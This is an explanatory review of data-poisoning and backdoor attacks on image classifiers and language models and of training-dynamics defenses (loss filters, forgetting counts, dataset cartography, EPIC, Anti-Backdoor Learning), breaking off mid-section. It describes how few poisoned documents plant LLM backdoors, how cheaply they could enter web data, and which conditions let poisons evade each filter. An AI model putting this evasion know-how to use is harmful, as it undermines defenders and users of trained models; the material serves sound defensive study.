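# Easily learned training-data poisons: why defenses based on training dynamics miss them, and how data attribution compares

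## Poisoned training data and three ways an example can be easy

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through the examples it learns from. A machine learning model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts these values using a collection of examples, such as photographs labeled with what they show, questions paired with answers, or web pages whose next word the model has to predict. Anyone who can add or alter examples in that collection can change what the trained model does without modifying the model directly. Researchers call the added or altered examples poisons.

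A dataset may hold millions of examples, too many for people to read, so defenders have looked for ways to detect poisons automatically. One method records how a model learns each example during training and discards the ones it learns badly. This method assumes that poisons are odd and that a model has more trouble learning odd examples than ordinary ones. Whether it works depends on what the attacker wrote and on what "trouble" means, since an example can be easy to learn in one respect and hard in another.

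### What an attacker can change

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates data poisoning from model poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the training procedure and gives the victim a corrupted model. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training examples and the victim trains on them as usual, so filtering the data might stop the attack.

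Each training example for a classifier has an input and a label, which is the answer the model should give. A dirty-label poison has a wrong label, while a clean-label poison has one that a human checker would accept. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used both kinds to make a language model judge any text containing "James Bond" as positive. Their dirty-label poisons were hostile sentences about James Bond labeled "positive". Their clean-label poisons were faintly favorable sentences with the right label, such as a remark that the characters were bland but James Bond saved the film. With a hundred dirty-label poisons, the trained model misjudged 92.8% of negative test texts that mentioned the name. Clean-label poisons were less effective, with an error rate of 55.6% for a hundred poisons and 77.6% for four hundred.

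The James Bond attack uses poisons to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with photographs. The attacker pastes a small red square onto a few training pictures and labels them all "dog". The trained model still recognizes a horse, but answers "dog" if someone adds the red square to the picture. A tester who does not know the trigger sees a model that works normally.

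Triggers can also look natural. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels, and the trained model leaned toward "cat" whenever a hat appeared. They argue that a defender can't distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature of the data without assuming something about the data or the attack. If they are right, every defense relies on such an assumption, and an attacker who knows it can try to violate it.

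Some poisons work without a trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained language models on small amounts of text that favored one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The models then assigned higher probability to statements favoring that company.

### Why a few hundred documents matter

Language models are first pretrained to predict text, mostly from the public web, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Larger models train on more text. For years, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, so the largest models would be protected by the amount of poisoned text an attack would need.

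Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on roughly twenty tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. Each poisoned document consisted of a snippet of a real document, a trigger string and several hundred random tokens, and was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and at none with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Charts that Anthropic published alongside the paper show that the two largest models stayed coherent after the trigger until they had trained on somewhat more than a hundred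 poisoned documents, after which their coherence fell steeply.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. The backdoor in these experiments made a model comply with harmful requests. How often it worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

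The figure of 250 does not hold for every backdoor. Gibberish is simple to teach, and the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining did not survive later training on the kind of clean data that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complex behavior, in which an AI agent runs an attacker's command on the user's machine. That backdoor did survive, but a few thousand documents left only a faint trace of it, and a strong one required a far larger share of the text. Still, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs does not grow in proportion to the dataset.

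Getting a few hundred documents into a training set also looks feasible. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of doing so by posting comments under web pages. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a large public web crawl had comments, 72% of comments placed there survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to discard poor text. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of 0.13% per page. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Poisoning image data may cost even less. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a 2026 survey, cites a cost of about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public dataset of captioned images.

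An attack that needs so few poisons is hard to stop by filtering. A filter that finds 60% of 250 poisons leaves 100, which was too few for the attack to work. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant 1,000, leaving 400 after filtering.

### Loss and loss curves

*ToxScreen* (2026) considers an auditor who has a finished model but not its training data, and so must look for the backdoor in the model's behavior. A developer who has the dataset can also train a model on it and measure how the model learns each example.

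Training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the model answers a handful of examples, and a formula scores how wrong the answers are. The gradient gives, for every parameter, the direction and rate at which a slight change would alter that score. The training program adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the score, then moves on to the next handful. This procedure is called gradient descent. Because each step is based only on the current handful, it can make the model get another example wrong that it previously got right.

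The score is the loss. Usually it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gives to the correct answer:

loss = −ln *p*

If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. At 0.6 it is 0.51, at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The loss is therefore much higher for a confident mistake than for an uncertain answer. For a longer text, the loss is usually the average over its tokens. The "correct" answer is whatever the dataset lists, so if a horse with a red square is labeled "dog", the loss is low when the model answers "dog".

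By this measure, the gibberish poisons of Souly and colleagues should be hard, because no model can guess a random token it has not seen before. They also planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, using documents that continue in machine-translated German after the trigger. A model trained on German should predict most of that text well after the first few German words. Both backdoors worked, but a filter that removes high-loss examples would be much more likely to catch the gibberish than the German text.

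An epoch is one complete pass through the dataset. Classifiers typically train for many epochs, and a defender can record each example's loss after every one to get that example's loss curve. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned image classifiers and, after each epoch, recorded the loss on every training image and whether the model classified it correctly. Language model pretraining often makes only one pass, so the defender has to pause training at intervals and measure the losses separately, which takes extra computation.

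How well loss distinguishes poisons from clean examples depends heavily on when it is measured. Wan and colleagues found that their dirty-label poisons stood out by their high loss after two epochs of training, but far less after six, because by then the model had learned them too. Large models tend to finish training with a loss close to zero on nearly all their training data, as *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024) notes, so the final loss alone does little to tell examples apart.

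### Three senses of "easy"

An example is already fitted if its loss is low before the model trains on it. It is quickly learned if its loss falls early in training. It is rarely forgotten if it undergoes few forgetting events, in which the model misclassifies an example it had been classifying correctly. These three properties often occur together, but they don't have to.

In this invented example, a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has had some earlier training and now trains for four epochs on new pictures. Each cell below gives the probability the model assigns to the listed label, with the loss in brackets. If the probability is below 0.5, the model gets the picture wrong.

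| Photograph | Before training | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with a red square, label "dog" (poison) | 0.02 (3.91) | 0.90 (0.11) | 0.97 (0.03) | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.99 (0.01) |
| Cat in poor light, label "cat" | 0.90 (0.11) | 0.40 (0.92) | 0.80 (0.22) | 0.45 (0.80) | 0.85 (0.16) |
| Hairless cat, label "cat" | 0.10 (2.30) | 0.15 (1.90) | 0.30 (1.20) | 0.70 (0.36) | 0.95 (0.05) |

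The poison has a high loss before training, but the model learns it within one epoch and never forgets it. The cat in poor light starts with the lowest loss of the pictures, but the model forgets it twice. The hairless cat takes three epochs to learn and then stays learned. A defender who removed the picture with the highest average loss over the four epochs would delete the hairless cat, and one who counted forgetting events would delete the cat in poor light. Both would miss the poison, which stands out only in its loss before training.

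In real data, too, how early a model learns an example is only loosely related to how often it later forgets it. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, introduced the forgetting event, in which a model misclassifies a training example it previously got right. They did so partly because earlier researchers had called an example easy if its loss was small, or if the model got it right after one epoch, without checking whether the model later forgot it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 31% of the training images were never forgotten in any of five training runs. The rank correlation between how soon the model first got an image right and how often it later forgot it was 0.56, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

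Daga and Ramu found a weaker link in fine-tuning. They measured each image's loss after five epochs of training only the model's last layer, and compared it with the rate at which a different run forgot the image. The correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.43. Noise partly explains why they were low, since forgetting rates from two runs of the same model correlated at only 0.37 to 0.59. Even so, early loss is a poor substitute for measuring forgetting directly.

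The relation can reverse when forgetting is measured differently. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues counted an example as forgotten once a privacy attack could no longer tell that the model had trained on it. By that measure, the model forgot high-loss images more slowly than easy ones. Some scores also combine different senses of "easy". *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) defines "learning speed" as the share of epochs in which the model classifies an example correctly. Over the four epochs in the table, the cat in poor light and the hairless cat would both score one half, though the model repeatedly forgot one and was slow to learn the other.

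### Measuring attacks and filters

The attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. It was 92.8% in the James Bond experiment. Researchers usually report it with the model's accuracy on clean inputs, because a defense isn't useful if it ruins the model.

Most filters give each example a suspicion score, and the defender removes everything above some cutoff. The true positive rate is the share of poisons removed, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples removed by mistake. Lowering the cutoff tends to raise both. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all possible cutoffs. The area under it, the ROC-AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen poison scores higher than a randomly chosen clean example. A perfect filter has an ROC-AUC of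 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the filter tends to give poisons lower suspicion scores than clean examples, as expected if it flags hard examples and the poisons are easy.

ROC-AUC can make a filter look better than it is when poisons are rare. Suppose a dataset of a million examples contains 250 poisons, and a filter catches 90% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. This looks excellent on the ROC curve, but the filter has removed 225 poisons and about 10,000 clean examples, so its precision, the share of removed examples that are poisons, is about 2%. The precision-recall curve plots precision against the true positive rate, also called recall. The area under it suits rare poisons because it drops when clean examples far outnumber poisons among those removed. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC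 Plot*, make the general case for using it on data where one class is scarce. How much low precision matters depends on the purpose. A developer with plenty of data may not miss 1% of it, while an investigator looking for the source of an attack would have to read about 10,000 clean examples.

The measure of a defense is the attack success rate after the defender removes the suspected poisons and retrains the model. A filter based on learning difficulty can help if the poisons are as hard to learn as mislabeled images tend to be. But the attacker can design poisons that the model already fits, learns immediately or rarely forgets. How well does each defense work against these poisons?

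## Filters that look for examples the model finds hard

Filters that discard hard examples were first developed to remove accidentally mislabeled data. Image datasets often take their labels from search queries or crowd workers, and both sources produce many errors. A network that trains for long enough learns the wrong labels along with the right ones and then does worse on new images. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers developed several scores for identifying mislabeled examples by how a network learns them. Defenders against poisoning adopted the idea, assuming that a network learns poisons in much the same way as it learns mislabeled images.

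### Why wrong labels take longer to learn

Much of the evidence comes from Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained a small network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each example. When they used real images, the network classified some correctly in almost every run and others incorrectly in almost every run. When they used images of random noise, error rates differed between examples no more than chance would predict. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and only later memorize the examples that fit no pattern.

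For example, suppose a dataset has 5,000 pictures of cats, one of which is labeled "dog". Whenever the network trains on one of the other 4,999, the gradient strengthens the link between whiskers and "cat". The mislabeled picture's gradient weakens that link, but the correct pictures outnumber it, so its loss stays high until the network has fitted them. Their gradients shrink as their losses approach zero, and the network can then fit the mislabeled picture through some detail that no other picture has, such as a stain on the carpet.

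This argument holds only if the wrong label contradicts many similar examples and few other examples support it. A hundred poisons that share a trigger and a wrong label support one another, since each teaches the network the same rule.

Networks don't always learn even ordinary wrong labels last. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks trained on arithmetic problems memorized the wrong answers before they learned the right ones, and that the gap was wider when fewer answers were wrong. A similar order appeared early in training on handwritten digits. The order depends on how the model is trained. These experiments used the whole dataset in each training step, which developers of large models don't do, so the usual order, with wrong labels learned last, may still hold for most filters in practice.

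### Four scores for difficulty

The simplest score is the loss itself. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, used it to train networks on data in which up to half the labels were wrong. Their method trains two networks side by side. For every handful of examples, each network computes the losses and picks out the examples with the smallest ones, and the other network trains on those. A network that selects its own training data tends to repeat its early mistakes, while two networks with different starting points make different mistakes and can partly correct each other. The share of examples kept after *T* epochs is

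R(*T*) = 1 − τ × min(*T*/10, 1)

where τ is the fraction of wrong labels. If half the labels are wrong, the share falls to 95% after one epoch, 75% after five and 50% after ten. The networks therefore see nearly everything while they are learning the general pattern, and less as the danger of memorization grows. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels changed at random, ordinary training reached a test accuracy of 48.9%, and co-teaching reached 74.0%.

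Han and colleagues assumed that they knew τ, the fraction of labels that are wrong. Someone cleaning up crowd workers' labels can estimate τ by checking a sample by hand. But a sample is unlikely to reveal 250 poisons among millions of documents, so a defender against poisoning has to guess how much data to discard.

Another score is the number of forgetting events, which ignores the size of the loss. Checking every example after every training step would be far too slow, so Toneva and colleagues checked each one only when it came up in training. To test the count on wrong labels, they changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random. The examples the network forgot most often had changed labels, and it never learned a changed label without later forgetting it. An example that the network never learns has no forgetting events, so Toneva and colleagues put such examples at the top of the ranking,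 as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often.

Forgetting counts did much worse in a later comparison. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) changed 10% of the labels and trained until the network classified every training example correctly or 100 epochs had passed. On CIFAR-10, the forgetting count had an ROC-AUC of 0.58, barely better than random. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it was 0.30, so examples with wrong labels usually looked easier than those with right ones. Maini and colleagues suspect that the network learned many wrong labels so late that it had little time left to forget them.

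Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, summarized each example's history in two numbers. If *p*ₑ is the probability that the model gives to the listed label after epoch *e*, and training lasts *E* epochs, then

confidence: μ = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_E) / *E*

variability: σ = √( [(*p*₁ − μ)² + … + (*p*_E − μ)²] / *E* )

Plotting confidence against variability gives a map of the dataset. Examples with high confidence and low variability are "easy-to-learn", those with low confidence and low variability are "hard-to-learn", and those with high variability are "ambiguous". In the invented cat-and-dog example from earlier, the cat with the red square has a confidence of 0.96 and a variability of 0.04, which puts the poison among the easy examples. The cat in poor light has 0.63 and 0.20, and the hairless cat has 0.53 and 0.32.

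Swayamdipta and colleagues tested the map on WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 fill-in-the-blank puzzles that require common sense. They flipped 1% of the labels, retrained the model, and found that confidence alone perfectly separated flipped from unflipped examples in a balanced test. The test was favorable because they had flipped only the labels of easy-to-learn examples. When they applied the same rule to the original data and checked a sample by hand, 67% of the flagged puzzles were mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. For SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the figures were 76% and 4%.

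Maini and colleagues proposed scoring training examples by how quickly a network forgets them. They split the dataset into two random halves, trained a network on the first half, and then continued training it on only the second. The score for a first-half example is the epoch of this second stage after which the network never again predicts the example's given label. The network quickly forgets a mislabeled cat because the second half contains many similar cats with the right label. It takes longer to forget a rare example because the second half contains little that resembles it, and so little that would change the network's answer.

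Maini and colleagues compared how well each of these scores found the wrong labels. The table gives the ROC-AUC on three image datasets, including MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch after which the example stays correct | 0.973 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Share of epochs in which it is correct | 0.998 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Confidence, summed over epochs | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.860 |
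| Forgetting events | 0.377 | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.997 | 0.938 | 0.865 |

Second-split forgetting does well throughout, but on each dataset one of the simpler scores slightly beats it. Its results also depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. The network forgets nothing if the steps in the second stage are very small and everything if they are very large.

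All four scores are now several years old, and researchers still use them, mostly for purposes other than catching attackers. *ChronoSelect* (2025), a method for training on wrong labels, calls the small-loss idea a cornerstone of the field. *Smart Cuts* (2025) uses the map to prune hard-to-learn examples from data on software vulnerabilities. In *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025), a baseline based on forgetting counts chooses a small training set by keeping the examples with the most forgetting events. Loss cutoffs have also had problems in newer settings. *Differential-informed Sample Selection Accelerates Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that when models learn to match images with captions, the scores of clean and mismatched pairs increasingly overlap as training continues.

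*GradSentry* (2026) screens language-model training data for poisons using gradients instead of the loss history. Before fine-tuning starts, it computes each example's gradient for the model's output layer and measures how evenly that gradient spreads over different directions. The reasoning is that a clean example mostly reinforces directions that are already strong in the pretrained model, while a backdoor example pushes in several directions at once. The method still depends on poisons being unusual for the model, but it measures this differently.

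### A high-loss filter on a language model

Wan and colleagues tested a high-loss filter against their own James Bond attack. They fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets, half on sentiment and half on toxic language. The training data included 100 dirty-label poisons, about 2% of the total. After two epochs, they computed the loss on every training example and removed the examples with the highest loss.

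Removing 6.3% of the data, or roughly 315 of about 5,000 examples, caught 50 poisons, half the total. About five in six of the removed examples were clean. Wan and colleagues then retrained the model on the remaining data. It misjudged 35.2% of the attacked test inputs, compared with 92.8% without a defense, and its accuracy on clean validation examples fell by 3.0%.

The result depended heavily on the checkpoint, meaning the saved copy of the model that supplied the losses.

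| Model used to compute the losses | Data removed to catch half the poisons |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.4% |
| After two epochs | 6.3% |
| After six epochs | 53.2% |

Removing examples at random would catch half the poisons at 50%, so the filter with the six-epoch model was slightly worse than chance.

Before fine-tuning, the model has a high loss on almost every example, because it hasn't learned the tasks yet. A hostile sentence with the label "positive" stands out a little, but so do many clean examples. After two epochs, the model gets most of the clean data right and still gets the James Bond examples wrong. After six, it has learned those too. The attack's success rate fits this account, since it rose most between the third and sixth epochs.

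At a good checkpoint, therefore, the model has learned the clean data but not the poisons. Wan and colleagues could find such a checkpoint because they knew which examples were poisons. A defender who doesn't know this can watch for accuracy on clean validation data to level off, which shows when the model has learned the clean data but not whether it has also learned the poisons.

The same gap means that stopping training early can defend a model. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) notes that researchers also recommend early stopping for ordinary wrong labels. When Wan and colleagues stopped after two epochs instead of ten, the attack succeeded on 21.4% of inputs instead of 92.8%, and validation accuracy was 4.5% lower. Training for all ten epochs with a tenth of the learning rate reduced the attack's success rate to 29.9% but lowered accuracy by 8.0%. Stopping early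 thus gave better protection than filtering and retraining, but reduced accuracy somewhat more.

The filter results apply only to dirty-label poisons, and to ones that should be unusually easy to catch with a loss filter. To make the attack strong, Wan and colleagues picked sentences that mentioned James Bond often and that another model rated as very negative. They didn't report how well the filter works on their clean-label poisons, although early stopping weakened those too.

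The filter did poorly in later tests on other attacks. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested it on poisons that teach a model to refuse certain requests. With 10,000 training examples, 1% of them poisons, removing the half with the highest loss caught only 48% of the poisons, no better than chance. The paper suggests this happened because the model had already learned how to refuse. But the cause may be the late checkpoint, since this model had trained for six epochs and Wan and colleagues' filter also did no better than chance at six epochs.

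*PoisonedParrot* (2025) avoided the checkpoint problem by using a separate, ready-made language model to measure the text's perplexity, which rises with the average loss per token. Perplexity could not distinguish the poisons, which were meant to make a model reproduce copyrighted text, from clean examples.

### Filtering by isolated gradients

Loss measures how wrong the model is on an example, while the gradient also shows which way the example pushes the parameters. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) introduces EPIC, a filter that discards examples whose gradients resemble no others. EPIC is mainly meant to stop attacks that make an image classifier misclassify one particular picture, the target. The attacker makes tiny changes to about 1% of the training pictures, leaving their labels alone, so that training on the altered pictures moves the parameters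 in nearly the same direction as training on the target with a wrong label.

Yang and colleagues tried different combinations of 500 poisoned pictures and found that about 8% of the pictures were responsible for the attack's success when the network trained from scratch. These pictures did not have the highest loss or the lowest confidence, and filters based on either measure mostly removed clean pictures.

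Yang and colleagues explain this by the limit on how much the attacker may change a picture. Within that limit, only a few pictures can come to imitate the target's gradient. Those that do start from different places, so during training their gradients move away from the rest of their class and also differ from one another. EPIC looks for this isolation as follows:

1. Train on all the data for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs.
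2. Compute a gradient for each example, using only the part that belongs to the input of the network's last layer, to save time.
3. In each class, choose a set of medoids, which are actual examples picked so that every other example has one of them close by. The medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data.
4. Assign every example to its nearest medoid.
5. Discard each medoid that has no example assigned to it except itself.
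6. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 5 every few epochs.

Against the strongest attack on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, EPIC cut the success rate from 45% to 1%, while test accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. With the smallest set of medoids, the attack succeeded 2.3% of the time and accuracy was 92.5%. When only the last layer of a pretrained network was trained, EPIC cut another attack's success rate from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy. EPIC did less well against Sleeper Agent, the only backdoor attack in the experiments, which still succeeded on 11.6% of inputs, down from 78.5%, while accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.3%. EPIC added 10 to 32 minutes to a 78-minute training run.

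These results depend on the poisons being isolated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about EPIC would try to produce clusters of effective poisons. They argue that this would take a lot of computation and might weaken the attack, but they didn't test it. Since EPIC discards a medoid only if it is alone in its cluster, two poisons with nearly identical gradients could in principle both escape removal. An attacker who pastes the same red square onto hundreds of similar pictures and gives them the same label might get such clusters without trying.

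### The cost to rare examples

A filter for hard examples also removes clean ones, and it tends to remove the rare ones first. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) explains why losing rare examples matters. Most categories consist of a few common types and a long tail of rare ones. A dataset of cat pictures may contain a single hairless cat, and a model can learn to recognize the next one only by memorizing that picture. One rare type hardly affects accuracy, but the many rare types together make up a substantial share of the pictures the model will later have to classify. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found experimentally that memorizing unusual examples improves accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

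During training, the only hairless cat in a dataset looks much like a mislabeled picture, even if its label is correct. In both cases the other examples suggest a different label, and the model has to memorize the exception. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, describes rare, correctly labeled examples and mislabeled ones as statistically indistinguishable during training.

To measure the overlap, Maini and colleagues sorted the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad ones, each with five subgroups that ranged from 500 pictures down to 32. The network tended to learn pictures from smaller subgroups later, but second-split forgetting had little to do with subgroup size. Removing the latest-learned pictures from CIFAR-10 and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Removing the pictures that the network forgot first in the second stage did less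 harm than random removal, and it improved accuracy when the data contained wrong labels. The main advantage of second-split forgetting over the simpler scores is that it finds about as many wrong labels while discarding fewer useful examples.

Other experiments also indicate that hard examples are valuable. Toneva and colleagues removed 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at a time and found that accuracy fell more when the removed pictures had more forgetting events, except among the most forgotten pictures, some of which probably had wrong labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the hardest third of WinoGrande. Its accuracy rose from 86.0% to 87.2% on a separately built test but fell from 79.7% to 77.9% on WinoGrande's own validation questions.

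A small drop in overall accuracy, such as the 3.0% in the James Bond experiment, can therefore hide a larger drop for particular groups of examples. A model might do as well as before on common cats but no longer recognize hairless ones. Similarly, a language model might get worse at a minority dialect or a specialist subject.

### When each score fails

A defender who pays this price still catches only some poisons. Each score misses a poison under a definite condition.

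| Score | The poison survives if |
|---|---|
| Loss at one checkpoint | Its loss at that checkpoint is below the cutoff |
| Forgetting events | The model learns it and keeps it, or learns it too late to forget it often |
| Mean confidence | The probability of its listed label, averaged over all epochs, is above the cutoff |
| Second-split forgetting | Training on the second half of the data does not change the model's answer to it |
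| EPIC | It never becomes a medoid that stands alone |

A poison's mean confidence depends on how long the model trains. Suppose the model gives the poison's label a probability near 0 for the first two epochs and near 1 after that. The poison's mean confidence is then about 0.5 after four epochs and 0.9 after twenty. Clean examples learned from the start stay near 1, so longer training narrows the gap between them and the poison.

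Second-split forgetting has a weakness against backdoor poisons that it doesn't have against scattered labeling mistakes. A random split puts about half the poisons in each half of the data. The second stage of training would then keep reinforcing the backdoor, so the model would be unlikely to forget the poisons from the first half.

An attacker only has to meet the condition for the filter the defender uses. A poison that the model learns in the first epoch and never forgets meets all of the first three conditions, provided that the defender computes the losses after that epoch. If the poisons also have lower loss than the clean data, a filter that discards high-loss examples increases the poisons' share of the training set. With 100 such poisons among 5,000 examples, discarding the half with the highest loss removes only clean examples and raises the poisons' share from 2% to 4%.

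## Poisons that are learned quickly, and filters that remove them

High-loss filters rely on models having trouble learning poisons. But in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found that image classifiers fitted backdoor poisons within a few epochs, well before they fitted the clean pictures. This finding led to a family of defenses that treat the examples with the lowest loss as suspect. These defenses do well in tests where poisons make up several percent of the data. But clean examples can also have very low loss, and models learn some backdoors slowly.

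### Why a trigger can be easier than the task

Suppose a tenth of the pictures in a ten-class dataset show the same small red square and are labeled "dog". A training step on 100 pictures then includes about ten poisons and nine clean pictures of cats. The cats differ in pose, color and background, so their gradients only partly agree. The square looks the same in every poison, so the poisons' gradients all strengthen the same link between the square and "dog".

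The square also predicts the label perfectly. If no clean picture contains it, no gradient weakens the link between the square and the label. A poisoned cat picture still shows whiskers, which should count against "dog", but early in training the network hasn't learned that whiskers indicate a cat. So it can fit the poisons with one simple rule while it is still learning what cats and dogs look like.

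Two more general ideas, simplicity bias and shortcut learning, help explain this. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to fit simple patterns before complicated ones, as Arpit and colleagues observed with real and random images. Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a feature that predicts the labels in its training data but isn't what its designers wanted it to learn. For example, a classifier may recognize cows by the grass around them and then fail on a cow on a beach. A backdoor is a shortcut planted on purpose. *LoSplit* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the early fall in the poisons' loss to shortcut learning.

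Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this weakness. If a trigger is hard to learn, the attack either works less well or needs more poisons, which make it easier to notice. The argument assumes that the backdoor is among the strongest features in the data. It also doesn't cover poisons without a trigger, such as the altered pictures that EPIC is designed to detect.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

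Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine backdoor attacks in turn and plotted the average loss of the poisons and of the clean pictures. The poisons' loss fell faster than the clean pictures' loss in all nine cases, and for six attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. It generally fell faster for attacks with higher success rates and when the dataset contained more poisons.

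A filter for high loss does harm in this situation. Imagine 1,000 training pictures, 100 of them poisons, after two epochs:

| Pictures | Number | Probability of the listed label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Typical clean pictures | 500 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Less typical clean pictures | 300 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Rare clean pictures | 100 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

If the defender discards the 200 pictures with the highest loss, they lose all the rare pictures and 100 of the less typical ones. Every poison stays, so the poisons' share of the data rises from 10% to 12.5%. Discarding the 100 pictures with the lowest loss would remove all the poisons and nothing else.

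The second filter works here only because the defender checked the losses at the right time and discarded the right number of pictures. Suppose that training continues until the typical clean pictures also have a loss of 0.01. The defender then discards 100 pictures from a pool of 600 with about the same loss, so only about 17 of them are likely to be poisons. In practice, Li and colleagues found that after 20 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10, poisons made up only 26% of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss. Filtering earlier doesn't fully solve the problem, because some poisons still have a high loss at that point, and some attacks succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisons.

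Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore changes the training itself, first to keep the two groups apart and later to remove the backdoor. If ℓ is the ordinary loss on an example and γ is a chosen threshold, the first stage trains on

modified loss = ℓ if ℓ is above γ, and −ℓ if ℓ is below γ

Lowering −ℓ means raising ℓ, so this part of the procedure is called gradient ascent. Li and colleagues set γ to 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 for the listed label. Once the model becomes more confident than that about a picture, training pushes its loss back up. Clean pictures end up hovering around the threshold, while the poisons' loss falls so fast that it drops well below. The full procedure on CIFAR-10 takes 100 epochs:

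1. Train with the modified loss for 20 epochs.
2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. This percentage is the isolation rate.
3. Train normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, use a very small learning rate to lower the average loss on the remaining examples while raising it on the isolated ones.

In a test with a simple patch as the trigger, the modified loss raised the share of poisons among the isolated pictures from 26% to 100%, but the method isolated only 500 of the 5,000 poisons. Deleting those 500 and retraining from scratch left the attack success rate at 100%, while gradient ascent on the same 500 cut it to 3.04%. Because the poisons share one trigger and one label, using gradient ascent to break the link between them for some poisons breaks it for all. After deletion, the model can still learn the link from the many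 poisons that remain. With an isolation rate of 20%, deletion and retraining reduced the success rate to 11.21%.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, Anti-Backdoor Learning lowered the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%. The best of three older defenses, which had access to some clean data, reached 20.40%. With Anti-Backdoor Learning, average accuracy on clean pictures was 84.76%, slightly higher than without a defense. When half the dataset was poisoned, the method lowered the success rates of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%. When 70% was poisoned, it failed against two of the four.

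### Splitting the data more accurately

Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates suspected examples only once, so any poison it misses stays among the supposedly clean examples. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead revises the split after every epoch. It uses a clean pool, which starts with ten trusted pictures per class, and a polluted pool, which starts with the whole dataset. The model is trained on the clean pool with labels and on the polluted pool without them, so it learns from the poisoned pictures but not from the labels that would connect the trigger to the attacker's class.

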